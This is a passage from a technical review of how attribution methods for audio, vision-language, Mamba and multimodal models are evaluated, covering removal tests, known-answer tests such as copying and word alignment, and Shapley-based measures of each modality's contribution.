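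L-MAC's training objective closely matches these measures. Its term for the selected part improves the average drop, the average gain and input fidelity, and its term for the remainder improves faithfulness on spectrograms. The gradient methods and Listen to Interpret do not train on the classifier's response to masked sound.

The measures favour L-MAC because it is trained to find sounds that preserve the classifier's decision. The results are not circular, though, because Paissan and colleagues tested the decoder on different recordings from those used to train it. The high scores show that it can also find such sounds in new recordings, which is useful. It remains unclear whether the classifier relied on those sounds, because the decoder could also learn to leave gaps to which the classifier responds abnormally.

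Results from the optional second stage of training, which does not use the classifier, fit this reading, since scores fall as the weight on this stage rises. In the first experiment, the average increase was 36% without the stage and fell to 32%, 27% and 23% as its weight rose. Even 23% is well above Grad-CAM's 8.5%.

A remove-and-retrain test provides evidence that does not depend on the training objective. Paissan and colleagues removed the cells that L-MAC ranked highest and retrained the classifier. Averaged over three runs, accuracy fell faster than when they removed cells at random. The cells L-MAC ranks highest therefore carry information about the class, but the test did not compare L-MAC with Grad-CAM or any other method.

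### Multimodal language models

Liang and colleagues run deletion and insertion tests on the log-probability of the word being explained, with the preceding text held fixed. Let $s(I)$ be that log-probability for image $I$, let $B$ be the replacement image, and let $M_q$ select the fraction $q$ of pixels with the highest scores. Deletion measures the drop

$$s(I) - s\big((1-M_q)\odot I + M_q\odot B\big),$$

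and insertion measures the gain from restoring the same pixels in the replacement image:

$$s\big(M_q\odot I + (1-M_q)\odot B\big) - s(B).$$

The evaluation focuses on removing or restoring 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels, to address the objection that these tests give the model unfamiliar inputs. With small changes, the effect of the highlighted region should show before the strangeness of a heavily masked image dominates the result. This argument is convincing for deletion but weaker for insertion, because restoring 10% of the pixels still leaves 90% of the image replaced.

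The table gives results for two of the four models tested, using captions of photographs and only words that name a visible object. "Raw readout" is the map TAM starts from, before it subtracts the maps of earlier words.

| Model and test | Share of pixels | Raw readout | TAM | Evidence recomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, deletion | 10% | 0.871 | 0.942 | 1.205 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, deletion | 20% | 1.540 | 1.587 | 1.885 |
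| Qwen2-VL-2B, deletion | 30% | 1.964 | 2.182 | 2.403 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, insertion | 10% | 1.786 | 2.000 | 2.209 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, insertion | 20% | 2.451 | 2.575 | 2.704 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, insertion | 30% | 2.736 | 2.792 | 2.825 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, deletion | 10% | 0.123 | 1.067 | 1.242 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, deletion | 20% | 0.287 | 1.630 | 1.817 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, deletion | 30% | 0.480 | 2.023 | 2.273 |
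| InternVL2.5-8B, insertion | 10% | 1.224 | 2.787 | 3.023 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, insertion | 20% | 2.294 | 3.401 | 3.489 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, insertion | 30% | 2.914 | 3.658 | 3.709 |

With natural logarithms, a drop of 1.205 means the word keeps about 30% of its original probability. On Qwen2-VL-2B, removing the top 10% of pixels leaves 30% of the probability when evidence recomposition ranks the pixels, 39% when TAM does and 42% when the raw readout does. The three methods rank in the same order on all four models and at every budget.

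For insertion on Qwen2-VL-2B, the lead over TAM shrinks from 0.21 at 10% to 0.03 at 30%, probably because both methods have restored most of the object by then and the choice of the last pixels hardly matters.

On InternVL2.5-8B, removing the raw readout's top 10% leaves the word with 88% of its probability, possibly because the raw map is fragmented. Removing scattered cells leaves most of an object visible, whereas removing a connected region hides it. TAM and evidence recomposition both filter their maps, so some of their advantage may come from smoothing. Liang and colleagues didn't include any gradient or search methods in this test, so it can't show how the three methods compare with them.

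The search methods start from this kind of test. Gu and colleagues score a set of regions $S$ by the probability of the answer when only $S$ is visible. An insertion curve plots this probability as the set grows, and the area under the curve is its average. Searching for sets with a high probability therefore means searching for a high insertion score. This goes further than L-MAC, which trains on other recordings, because the search uses the same image and model as the test.

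As expected, search methods lead in insertion and deletion tests. Gu and colleagues report that their starting points, CoPAIR and TRACE, gave the best results so far on ImageNet with three classifiers. They also report that TRACE followed by greedy search gave the best results among search methods for two multimodal language models answering questions about objects in an image.

In one example, a model wrongly answers "yes" when asked about an object. Starting the search from a TRACE set raises the area under the insertion curve from 0.772 to 0.889, so the resulting ordering restores the "yes" faster than the ordinary greedy search does. This solves the search problem better, but it doesn't necessarily better explain why the model said "yes" to the complete image, since the search may have picked partial images that the model handles oddly.

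Such methods are reasonable when the goal is to find which small part of the image is enough to produce the answer. Running the model on many parts and keeping the best one tests this directly, while a gradient map is only a guess that takes little compute. But the insertion score then measures how well the search worked, so it can't also serve as independent evidence that the method is more faithful than others.

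Deletion is a somewhat more independent test for these methods. In the main experiments, Gu and colleagues score only the image with the selected regions visible, not the one with them hidden. EAGLE's objective includes both scores, so neither showing nor hiding the regions is an independent test of it.

### Why the scores do not form one ranking

The size of a removal gap depends on the scale of the model's class scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten would make the gap ten times larger without changing any prediction or any map's ranking of the inputs. MambaLRP's gaps of 4.715 on Vim-S and 3.88 on VMamba-T are therefore not evidence that its maps are more faithful on Vim-S. Its gap on the medical biographies rises from 3.906 with the smallest language model to 7.083 with the largest, but larger class scores could produce this increase without any improvement in the maps. A random removal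 order provides a zero point for the gap, but no comparable result is available for its maximum.

Removal tests do not all measure the same quantity. L-MAC's results are percentages and differences in confidence, while Liang and colleagues report differences in log-probability for a single word. Even for the same model, Vision Mamba, Ali and colleagues tracked the share of images still classified correctly, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tracked the score of the predicted class. That score can lose most of its value without the predicted class changing, so the two measures can produce curves with quite different shapes.

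Even two tables in the same paper may not be comparable. In the L-MAC experiments, most values for noisy recordings are about half of those for mixtures of two recordings. The plain gradient's average drop is 15.8 for noisy recordings and 31.7 for mixtures, and L-MAC's input fidelity is 0.42 and 0.81. The plain gradient's complexity score, which measures only how widely a map spreads its values, is also about half as large for noisy recordings, at 5.48 compared with 11.06. Different recordings are unlikely to halve this score, so the two tables probably average their results differently.

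## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

Removal tests depend on how a model responds to damaged input. Another way to check an attribution method is to pick a task that a model can solve only by using particular parts of the input, and see whether the method gives those parts the highest scores.

A simple example is the noise-burst detector that Gupta and colleagues trained. Only the burst indicates the correct answer, so a faithful map has to highlight it, and theirs did. The map's poor removal score was therefore misleading.

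This kind of test depends on the model having used the intended parts. The model may have used something else if it fails the task, and may have found a shortcut even if it succeeds.

### Copying a string

Pitorro and Treviso trained a Mamba-1 and a Mamba-2 model from scratch, each with 13 million parameters and eight layers, to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. Each copied token has to come from the matching token in the source string. In a table of attribution scores with a row for each copied token and a column for each source token, the high scores should therefore lie along a diagonal.

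They used three measures. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a correct cell scores higher than an incorrect one, so random scores get about 0.5. Average precision is calculated by going down the ranking, taking the share of cells so far that are correct each time a correct cell appears, and averaging these shares. Recall at K is the share of all correct cells that are among the K highest-scoring cells.

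| Method | AUC, Mamba-1 | AUC, Mamba-2 | Average precision, Mamba-1 | Average precision, Mamba-2 | Recall at K, Mamba-1 | Recall at K, Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTIM (length) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| LaTIM (ALTI) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| LaTIM (ALTI-Logit) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-Attention | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
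| Mamba-Attribution | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | – | 0.22 | – | 0.20 | – |

LaTIM leads on both models, narrowly on Mamba-1's AUC and by a wide margin on Mamba-2. LaTIM and Mamba-Attention start from the same implicit attention weights, so LaTIM's lead over Mamba-Attention suggests that multiplying the weights by the tokens' content helps. MambaLRP has no Mamba-2 result because its rules exist only for Mamba-1.

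However, the right answer depended partly on the maps. Pitorro and Treviso saw that the high scores often lay next to the diagonal instead of on it, so they counted the three central diagonals as correct. A small shift is plausible, since the model predicts the next token from the current position and Mamba's convolution moves information between neighbouring positions. They also took the maps from the layer where they had seen copying happen, layer 4 in Mamba-1 and layer 3 in Mamba-2. They do not report copying accuracy for either model, so it is unclear how reliably the models did the task.

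### Translation and retrieval

In translation, the known answer is which source word corresponds to which translated word. Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned Mamba models on German–English and French–English translation and turned the attribution maps into links between words. In its simplest form, the alignment error rate is

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{2\,|A\cap G|}{|A|+|G|},$$

where $A$ is the set of links from the map and $G$ the reference set. If a map gives four links and three of them are among the five correct ones, the error is $1 - 6/9 = 0.33$. The table shows the errors for Mamba-1, so lower is better. People made one set of reference links by hand, and the other sets come from AwesomeAlign, a neural alignment program.

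| Method | Layers used | By hand, 130M | By hand, 370M | Automatic German, 370M | Automatic French, 370M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTIM (length) | best one | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| LaTIM (ALTI) | best one | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| MambaLRP | all | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| LaTIM (ALTI-Logit) | all | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mamba-Attention | best one | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
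| Mamba-Attribution | best one | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

On the hand-made links, MambaLRP comes close to the best version of LaTIM and beats the other two. It uses a single map for the whole model, whereas the methods marked "best one" could use the best of the larger model's 48 layers. If Pitorro and Treviso chose that layer by its error on the same sentences, part of LaTIM's lead comes from that choice.

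Word alignment also gives a less certain right answer than copying does. The German word "Bank" can mean a bench or a bank, and a model may translate it as "bench" because the verb in the sentence means "sit". The reference links connect only "Bank" and "bench", so a map that also highlighted the verb would get a worse score even if the model had used it.

In the retrieval task, the text contains made-up keys, each with a number, and the model has to give the number for one of them. Pitorro and Treviso report the models' accuracy and show heatmaps but do not score the attributions. On 1,024-token texts, a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters was right every time with one key, 58% of the time with two and 33% with four.

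In one example the model answered 4612365, the number for a different key, instead of 5661907. LaTIM's map highlighted these two numbers. Mamba-Attention also highlighted words such as "number for" and "determined", which Pitorro and Treviso call misleading. But "determined" may well have contributed to the mistake, because the wrong number belonged to the key "determined-consignment". Since the model failed the task, we can't use the correct number to determine what a faithful map should show.

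A second task, listing the three most frequent words in a passage, has the same problem. One word occurred 68 times, and LaTIM gave the first few occurrences much higher scores than the rest. This might explain why the model counted badly, or the map might be wrong about the later ones.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored MambaLRP's attributions in a retrieval test. They hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences and asked a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters to complete the phrase "The passkey is". They placed the passkey at eleven different depths in texts ranging from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Their measure, explanation-based retrieval accuracy, checks whether the positions of the $K$ most relevant tokens match the passkey's position.

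The MambaLRP paper reports that the method accurately identified the information that the model used. It sets $K$ to 2 because MambaLRP usually ranked the token just before the generated token as most relevant and the passkey second. Because this choice was based on MambaLRP's own explanations and the test included no other method, the result does not show whether MambaLRP does this better than other methods.

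One example from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues shows how the test can also mislead. The text contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300" as well as the real passkey, which was also 6300. The model gave the correct number, but MambaLRP traced its second part, 300, to the room number. They conclude that the model had relied on the wrong evidence. That conclusion assumes the map is accurate, which is what the test was supposed to check. Because the same digits appear in both places, the answer can't show which of them the model used, but changing the room number and asking again would.

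*Always Keep Your Promises* reports a related test on SQuADv2, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in an accompanying text. Its version of LRP reached top-1 attribution accuracies of 93.7% for RoBERTa-large and 95.1% for Flan-T5-large, both of which are transformers. The RoBERTa result may be easier to achieve than it appears, because models of that type usually answer by scoring each position in the text. Relevance that starts from the chosen position therefore has a direct path back to the word there.

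### MambaLRP's conflicting results

MambaLRP had the largest removal gap in its inventors' tests, but it has by far the lowest AUC in the copying test. These results conflict on whether it is better than Mamba-Attribution. MambaLRP does better in removal tests and on word alignment, but its AUC in copying is 0.40 to 0.83 lower. The results don't directly conflict on whether MambaLRP is better than LaTIM, which appeared later and was not in those removal tests.

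Negative scores could explain much of this. Suppose two correct cells have scores of 5 and −4, and three incorrect cells have scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The cell with 5 outranks all the incorrect cells and the cell with −4 outranks none, so the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Ranking by absolute value would raise it to 1. Average precision is 0.7 even with the signed scores, because one correct cell ranks first.

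MambaLRP's copying results have a similar pattern. If the labels cover a 50-by-50 table, the three diagonals contain 148 of 2,500 cells, so random scores would have an average precision of about 0.06. MambaLRP's average precision is 0.22, well above that, and its recall at K is level with Mamba-Attribution's, so it seems to rank some correct cells at the very top and others at the very bottom. In a removal test, a token that counts against the output belongs at the bottom, so signed scores can help there.

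Mamba-Attribution and the length and ALTI versions of LaTIM never give negative scores, so they avoid this problem. But ALTI-Logit can give negative scores and still reached 0.85, so negative scores are probably not the whole explanation.

The tests also measure different things. The copying labels describe how information moves between positions, and most of that movement may happen in a single layer. MambaLRP traces an output score back through every layer, so it can also assign relevance to tokens that help the model track its position in the string. The translation results are consistent with this explanation: LaTIM's whole-model version, ALTI-Logit, had errors of 0.68 to 0.71 on Mamba-1 in the table above, compared with 0.44 to 0.55 for the single-layer versions. MambaLRP's gate rule may add to the effect, since it sends half of the relevance at each gate directly to the current position.

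Differences in implementation are harder to assess. Each team ran the competing methods itself, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to write their own version of Mamba-Attribution for language models. MambaLRP did well on the hand-made alignments, so a simple coding error in Pitorro and Treviso's use of it seems unlikely unless the two experiments used different code.

Each method also does best in tests that its inventors ran. MambaLRP has some outside support. Kakati and Puhan, who propose a rival method, also found that it far outperformed most gradient methods in removal tests on images. The copying and alignment results for LaTIM come only from its inventors, Pitorro and Treviso.

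The copying test is good evidence that LaTIM is better at tracing how tokens influence one another within a layer, but weak evidence that MambaLRP's scores for an output are wrong. Repeating the test with the absolute values of MambaLRP's scores, and running LaTIM in removal tests, would show how much of the conflict is real.

### Phonemes with marked boundaries

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, tested explanations of a speech recogniser against linguists' markings of where each phoneme begins and ends. They chose phonemes rather than whole words because a recogniser may identify a word partly from its knowledge of language, in which case no stretch of sound is the right answer. The recordings, from the TIMIT dataset, are of 630 speakers all reading the same sentence.

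They used LIME to explain each phoneme by silencing segments of the recording. Each altered recording scores 1 if the phoneme still appears in its place in the transcript and 0 if it doesn't. The basic version silences segments anywhere in the sentence. LIME-WS silences only segments within a sliding window, since distant sounds rarely affect a phoneme. LIME-TS does the same, but with equal 70-millisecond segments instead of the linguists' segments.

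The table shows how often the correct segment was among the highest-ranked ones, with the result for a random ranking in brackets.

| Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.40 (0.00) | 0.62 (0.06) | 0.67 (0.13) |
| LIME-WS | 0.49 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.09) | 0.83 (0.15) |
| LIME-TS | 0.86 (0.03) | 0.96 (0.12) | 0.97 (0.16) |

LIME-TS has an easier target because nearly 40% of the marked phonemes overlap with more than one 70-millisecond piece, and Wu and colleagues count a hit if any of those pieces ranks high enough. This can't explain the whole lead, because even if every such phoneme had become a hit and the others had stayed at 49%, the top-1 score would be only $0.4 + 0.6\cdot 0.49 = 0.69$. The equal pieces may also work better because some phonemes are so short that silencing one changes little.

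The scores depend partly on the recogniser. Basic LIME ranked the correct segment first for 42% of phonemes spoken by men but 35% of those spoken by women. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, in which 70% of the speakers are men.

The error analysis also casts some doubt on the labels. The recogniser often mistook the vowel "er" for "uw" at the sixth position in the sentence. For female speakers, LIME-WS most often ranked the three segments after the vowel highest for this error. If those explanations are correct, the sounds after the vowel caused the mistake, and the segment labelled as the vowel is not the right answer.

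Wu and colleagues didn't test gradient or propagation methods, so their results don't show whether LRP or Integrated Gradients would find the phonemes. Evidence for newer speech recognisers seems thin. *Listening with Attention* (2026) cites the phoneme evaluation, and *Always Keep Your Promises* applies LRP to Whisper but reports only that its rules cover the model's operations. Time-aligned labels would also be less reliable as the right answer for a model like Whisper, which outputs words and can predict many of them from the preceding words.

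### Objects in photographs

For models that combine images and text, the usual test compares the attribution map for a word with a box or outline around the object the word names. Intersection over union divides the area the map and the outline share by the total area covered by either. If an object covers 20 cells and the map highlights 15, of which 10 are on the object, the score is $10/25 = 40\%$.

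Liang and colleagues compare 14 methods, including their own, on Qwen2-VL-2B. The table gives the maps' overlap with objects on three datasets, and a score that is high when the map for a function word such as "and" highlights little.

| Method | Overlap, COCO Caption | Overlap, GranDf | Overlap, OpenPSG | Function words, COCO Caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence recomposition | 29.35 | 23.32 | 29.20 | 91.57 |
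| TAM | 27.37 | 18.65 | 26.26 | 68.44 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 24.78 | 21.50 | 27.02 | 40.14 |
| Raw readout | 21.23 | 17.85 | 22.93 | 51.93 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.52 | 17.30 | 22.21 | 62.83 |
| Architecture Surgery | 15.69 | 16.59 | 19.83 | 63.82 |
| AttnLRP | 9.92 | 12.15 | 12.78 | 52.41 |
| Attention rollout | 5.74 | 7.21 | 7.94 | 96.50 |
| Rollout with gradients | 1.27 | 1.40 | 1.57 | 99.51 |

TAM gets a higher combined score than LLaVA-CAM on all three datasets, but LLaVA-CAM has better overlap on GranDf and OpenPSG. TAM's lead on those two datasets comes entirely from its function-word score. A nearly empty map also scores well on function words, as rollout with gradients shows, so a high score on them means little by itself.

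Architecture Surgery was originally a method for CLIP, but its result here is for a multimodal language model and may not carry over to dual encoders such as CLIP. For CLIP itself, Moeller and colleagues found that the match between words and objects varied greatly between object classes. This variation is hard to interpret because, if the scores for "surfboard" fall partly on the sea, the attribution method may be inaccurate, or CLIP may really use the sea to recognise surfboards.

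This ambiguity affects every test of this kind, because an outline shows where the object is, not what the model used. A model might recognise a fork by its prongs alone. If the prongs cover four of the fork's 20 cells, a perfectly faithful map has an overlap of 20%, while a map that fills in the whole fork gets 100%. The model may also use something outside the object. In one ImageNet photograph, MambaLRP highlighted a Chinese watermark, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues interpret as a misleading cue that the classifier had learned. An overlap test would count that map as a failure even if they are right. A language model that can predict a word from the preceding text may not have used the image at all.

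Liang and colleagues therefore treat overlap as a measure of plausibility. Overlap ranks evidence recomposition, TAM and the raw readout in the same order as their removal tests do, but the size of a gain in overlap is a poor guide to how much more faithful a map has become. On InternVL2.5-8B, evidence recomposition raised the overlap on COCO Caption from TAM's 19.98 to 32.16 and increased the drop in log-probability after deleting 10% of the pixels by 0.18. On Qwen2-VL-2B, it raised the overlap by only two points but increased the drop by 0.26.

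## Measuring how much each modality contributes

A language model may answer from the text alone, so researchers also measure each modality's overall contribution, either by adding up its attribution scores or by removing the modality.

### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, treat every text token and every image patch as a player and estimate its Shapley value $\phi_j$, its average effect over all orders in which the parts could be added. They then sum the absolute values within each modality and divide by the total:

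$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}.$$

Suppose a model scores how well a caption of two words matches an image of two patches.

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Text share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Case B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 40% |

In case B, the effects of the patches cancel, so without absolute values the text share would be 100%, although both patches affect the score. With absolute values, however, both cases get the same share, even though the image raises the score by 0.6 in case A and has no net effect in case B. The share measures how strongly a modality influences the output, not whether it helps.

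Parcalabescu and Frank wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy, because a model can use an image and still answer wrongly. Accuracy also fails when the task is to spot a mismatch between image and caption. A model that correctly rejects the caption "a cat" for a photograph of a dog will probably reject it for a blank image too, so removing the photograph does not lower accuracy.

### Vision-language models

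The original experiments covered six encoder models from 2019 to 2021. On VALSE, a benchmark that changes a short phrase in a correct caption, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for four versions of ALBEF. Earlier accuracy-based studies had disagreed about whether such models rely more on text or on images, and these results suggest that it depends on the model. It also depends on the input, since LXMERT's text share was 35.5% for photographs with their own captions and 62.8% for the same kind of photograph with a random caption.

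CLIP's even split may arise partly because its output is a sum of products, which the Shapley value divides equally between image and text when the reference values are zero.

*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) computes Shapley values for each output token of models that generate text. It rescales these values so that every output token counts equally, averages them over the tokens, and only then takes absolute values. On the question-answering dataset VQA, the text share ranged from 85% to 97% across four models with 7 billion parameters. This share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained their answers, so the image mattered more for the explanations than for the answers.

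A text share of 90% does not show that a model guessed from the question alone. To answer "What colour is the bus?", a model needs the question to determine that the answer is a colour, so hiding words of the question will change the output however much the model uses the image. It helps to measure the question and the answer options separately, as *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) does. It found that in larger video models, the video contributed less, the answer options contributed more, and the question contributed about the same. This pattern is more worrying than a high text share, because a model can use the options to answer by elimination.

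### Music and speech

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) applied the measure to two audio language models answering multiple-choice questions from the music-understanding benchmark MuChoMusic. Morais and Fuentes silenced short stretches of the waveform and replaced text tokens with a mask token. Qwen-Audio had an audio share of 23% and answered 44% of the questions correctly, while MU-LLaMA had an audio share of 50% and answered 30% correctly.

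MU-LLaMA's even split between audio and text is weak evidence that it uses the audio. The split would also be about 50% if the input had equal numbers of audio and text parts with random effects of similar size. Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy. The high-scoring stretches of audio were spread through the recording even when the question was about a single sound.

Qwen-Audio's low audio share, by contrast, understates its use of the audio. In the questions about a single sound that Morais and Fuentes inspected, the model's positive scores often fell on the right moment, such as when a bell rang. When they asked it to describe the recordings instead, its average audio share rose to 73% (the paper prints "0.73%", evidently meaning 0.73). The share therefore depends heavily on the task as well as the model.

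Speech recognition from sound and lip movements allows a better test, because adding noise should make a model rely less on the sound. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, tested six models on LRS3, a dataset of TED talks, and four on LRS2, a dataset of BBC programmes. The table gives audio shares on LRS2 as percentages. At −10 dB, the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

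| Model | Clean | 0 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4 | 62.2 | 52.7 | 46.0 |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9 | 57.3 | 48.8 | 42.7 |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 88.3 |

As expected, audio's share of the contribution fell as noise increased. On LRS3, it fell in most models from 63–73% in clean speech to 39–46% at −10 dB. Auto-AVSR's audio share hardly changed, which Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute to the model combining sound and video with learned weights that stay the same whatever the quality of the input.

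They conclude that the models are still too biased towards audio, since one would expect them to rely almost entirely on the lips in such noise. The size of the audio share doesn't establish this, because noisy sound that pushes the model away from a word counts as much as sound that supports it, and nobody knows what share an ideal recogniser would have. The share also describes a trained model on particular data rather than an architecture. Whisper-Flamingo's audio share at −10 dB, for example, was about 40% on LRS3 but 88% on LRS2, probably because its video encoder had been tuned to LRS3.

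### How the settings change the share

The size of the parts affects each modality's measured share because opposite effects cancel within a part but not between parts. If the two patches in case B were merged into one and their effects added up, the merged patch's Shapley value would be zero and the text share would rise from 40% to 100%.

Researchers usually try to split each modality into the same number of parts. Parcalabescu and Frank cut the image into more patches when the text is longer, which gave 16 patches for most inputs to the encoders and 36 for the text generators. Morais and Fuentes do the same with sound, so a ten-second recording with 100 text tokens is cut into stretches of a tenth of a second, which may be too short to contain a recognisable event. When they removed a worked example from the prompt, which left less text and longer stretches, the audio shares fell by only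 two or three points. This is reassuring, but the text and the stretches changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stretch length.

The value that replaces a hidden part can matter more. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) measured the share of attribution that went to medical tests a patient had not taken. One version of the model filled each gap with the average over the training patients. When that average was also the reference input, the missing tests got exactly 0% of the attribution, because their filled-in values did not differ from the reference. They got 17.8% when the reference values came from real patients. The studies of images, music and speech set hidden parts to zero, and Morais and Fuentes list the choice of a neutral sound as an open problem.

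The number of samples also affects the share. For $p$ parts, Parcalabescu and Frank sample $2p+1$ combinations of visible parts, or 81 for a typical caption and image with 40 parts. Sampling errors in signed values average out over a dataset, as they argue, but taking absolute values turns errors in both directions into positive contributions. Suppose the words' absolute values total 0.4 and each of 16 patches has small effects that average to zero. If sampling error makes every patch's estimate either 0.01 or −0.01, the image gets a share of $0.16/0.56 = 29\%$, and averaging over more images won't remove this share.

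Cappellazzo and colleagues used 2,000 combinations and found similar shares with two sampling methods. The results varied more with fewer combinations, especially in heavy noise.

The formula also varies between studies. If a patch has a rescaled score of 0.4 for one output token and −0.4 for the next, the 2024 version of MM-SHAP averages these to zero. The music and speech studies take absolute values before adding over tokens, so both effects count. A 90% text share for a vision-language model is therefore not directly comparable to a 77% share for an audio model.

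### Redundancy and interactions

A share also can't show how two modalities work together. Suppose modalities A and B together raise an output from 0 to 1. They may each add half, carry the same information, or be useful only in combination.

| Relation | A or B alone | Both | Drop when either is removed | Share of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate halves | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
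| Same information | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | −1 |
| Useful only together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |

The last column is the output with both modalities, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. It differs across the three cases, whereas the share is 50% in all of them.

When the input has many parts, redundancy can also make a usable modality's share very small. Suppose nine words and one image patch each reveal the answer on their own. The Shapley value divides the credit equally among the ten, so the image gets 10%, even though the model could answer from the image alone.

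A measure called InterSHAP reports interactions as a proportion of all effects. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) gives an example in which tissue images alone yield a risk score of 0.4, gene activity alone yields 0.6, and both together yield 1.05. The interaction is 0.05, about 5% of the total. (The paper gives 2.4%, because it leaves half of the interaction in the effect of the tissue images.)

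Measured proportions can be similarly small. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a training objective meant to encourage synergy raised the proportion from 5.78% to 7.32% on the humour dataset UR-FUNNY and from 1.34% to 2.54% on the medical dataset MIMIC. Such an increase is ambiguous if the measure ignores signs. *MSCR* (2026) uses a version that always lies between 0 and 1, so redundancy could raise it as much as synergy. Keeping the sign helps, but *MultiSHAP* (2025), which scores pairs of patches and words, notes that a negative interaction can mean either redundancy or conflict.

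Interactions can also show that a modality is useful alongside others even when its average contribution is close to zero. In one task in *Lluna* (2026), subtitles had an average contribution of −0.007 but an interaction of about 0.029 with both sound and video.

### Removing or restoring a whole modality

Removing a whole modality is simpler and needs no sampling. Cappellazzo and colleagues did this too. In clean speech, removing the video barely changed the word error rate in any of the six models, although the video's share was between 27% and 37% for most of them. Removing the sound from clean speech raised the error rate by a factor of ten to a hundred in most models.

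This is probably because the video helps when part of the sound is missing, as it is in most of the combinations behind a Shapley value but not in a clean recording. Redundancy alone can't explain it, because the four models trained only on sound and video together fail almost completely with video alone. Removing a modality is therefore a better test of what the model needs in normal use, while the Shapley share better reflects what it could draw on if the sound had gaps.

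The sign of a contribution also matters for whole modalities. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) computes Shapley values from the change in accuracy when video, sound or text is corrupted. Sound had a negative value for seven of the ten models, so intact sound lowered their accuracy on average. On the synthetic data, Gemini 2.0's values were 0.07 for video, −0.24 for sound and 0.25 for text. Taking absolute values would have given sound a 43% share and hidden that it lowered accuracy.

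Removing an input can also test how well a model predicts its own reliance on that input. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tests this in ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers gave each model only one of two inputs, and the model answered and predicted what it would answer with the other input restored. They then supplied both inputs and compared the answers. The table gives median rates of change.

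| Task | The two inputs | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | plot summary, poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow in a graph | text and image of the same graph | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | two sets of camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |
| Parity of a function | text and image of the same function | 0% | 7.4% |

The actual rate was higher than the predicted one in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. The prompt explains part of the gap, since it told the models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Without that hint, the median prediction of two models on film genres rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still below the lowest actual rate on the task, 51.0%. The film test also counts any change in the set of genres, but a looser rule lowered the actual rate only to 62.9%.

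In the graph problems, adding a second modality often changed the answer even though the text and the image contained the same information, presumably because the models process one form better than the other.

When given both inputs, models also overstated how often one alone would have been enough. For film genres, they indicated that neither input alone would have led to their answer in 14.3% of cases, but the actual figure was 38.0%.

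Removal can't show which input the model used if each input alone reproduces the full answer. This happened for 59.3% of the driving questions, where annotators had marked which camera view contains the evidence. When removal did single out one set of views, it picked the marked one 86.9% of the time, compared with 97.3% for the models' own accounts. But the marks, like object outlines, show only where the evidence is, and Javadov and colleagues found that asking models for an account changes some of their answers.

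In medicine, a modality is often missing because nobody has ordered the test. Kamalov's model predicts whether mild cognitive impairment will turn into Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. For 307 people with complete records, Kamalov hid every combination of four costly modalities (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and genotype), then restored them to see how the prediction changed.

Across five ways of handling missing modalities, absent modalities received 12% to 23% of the attribution with the real-patient reference, and 28% to 45% when all four were absent. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and considers it unfaithful, because an absent test contains no information about the patient. It may still be faithful to the model, since a filled-in value can influence the prediction, but a doctor who saw the score could easily mistake it for evidence about the patient.

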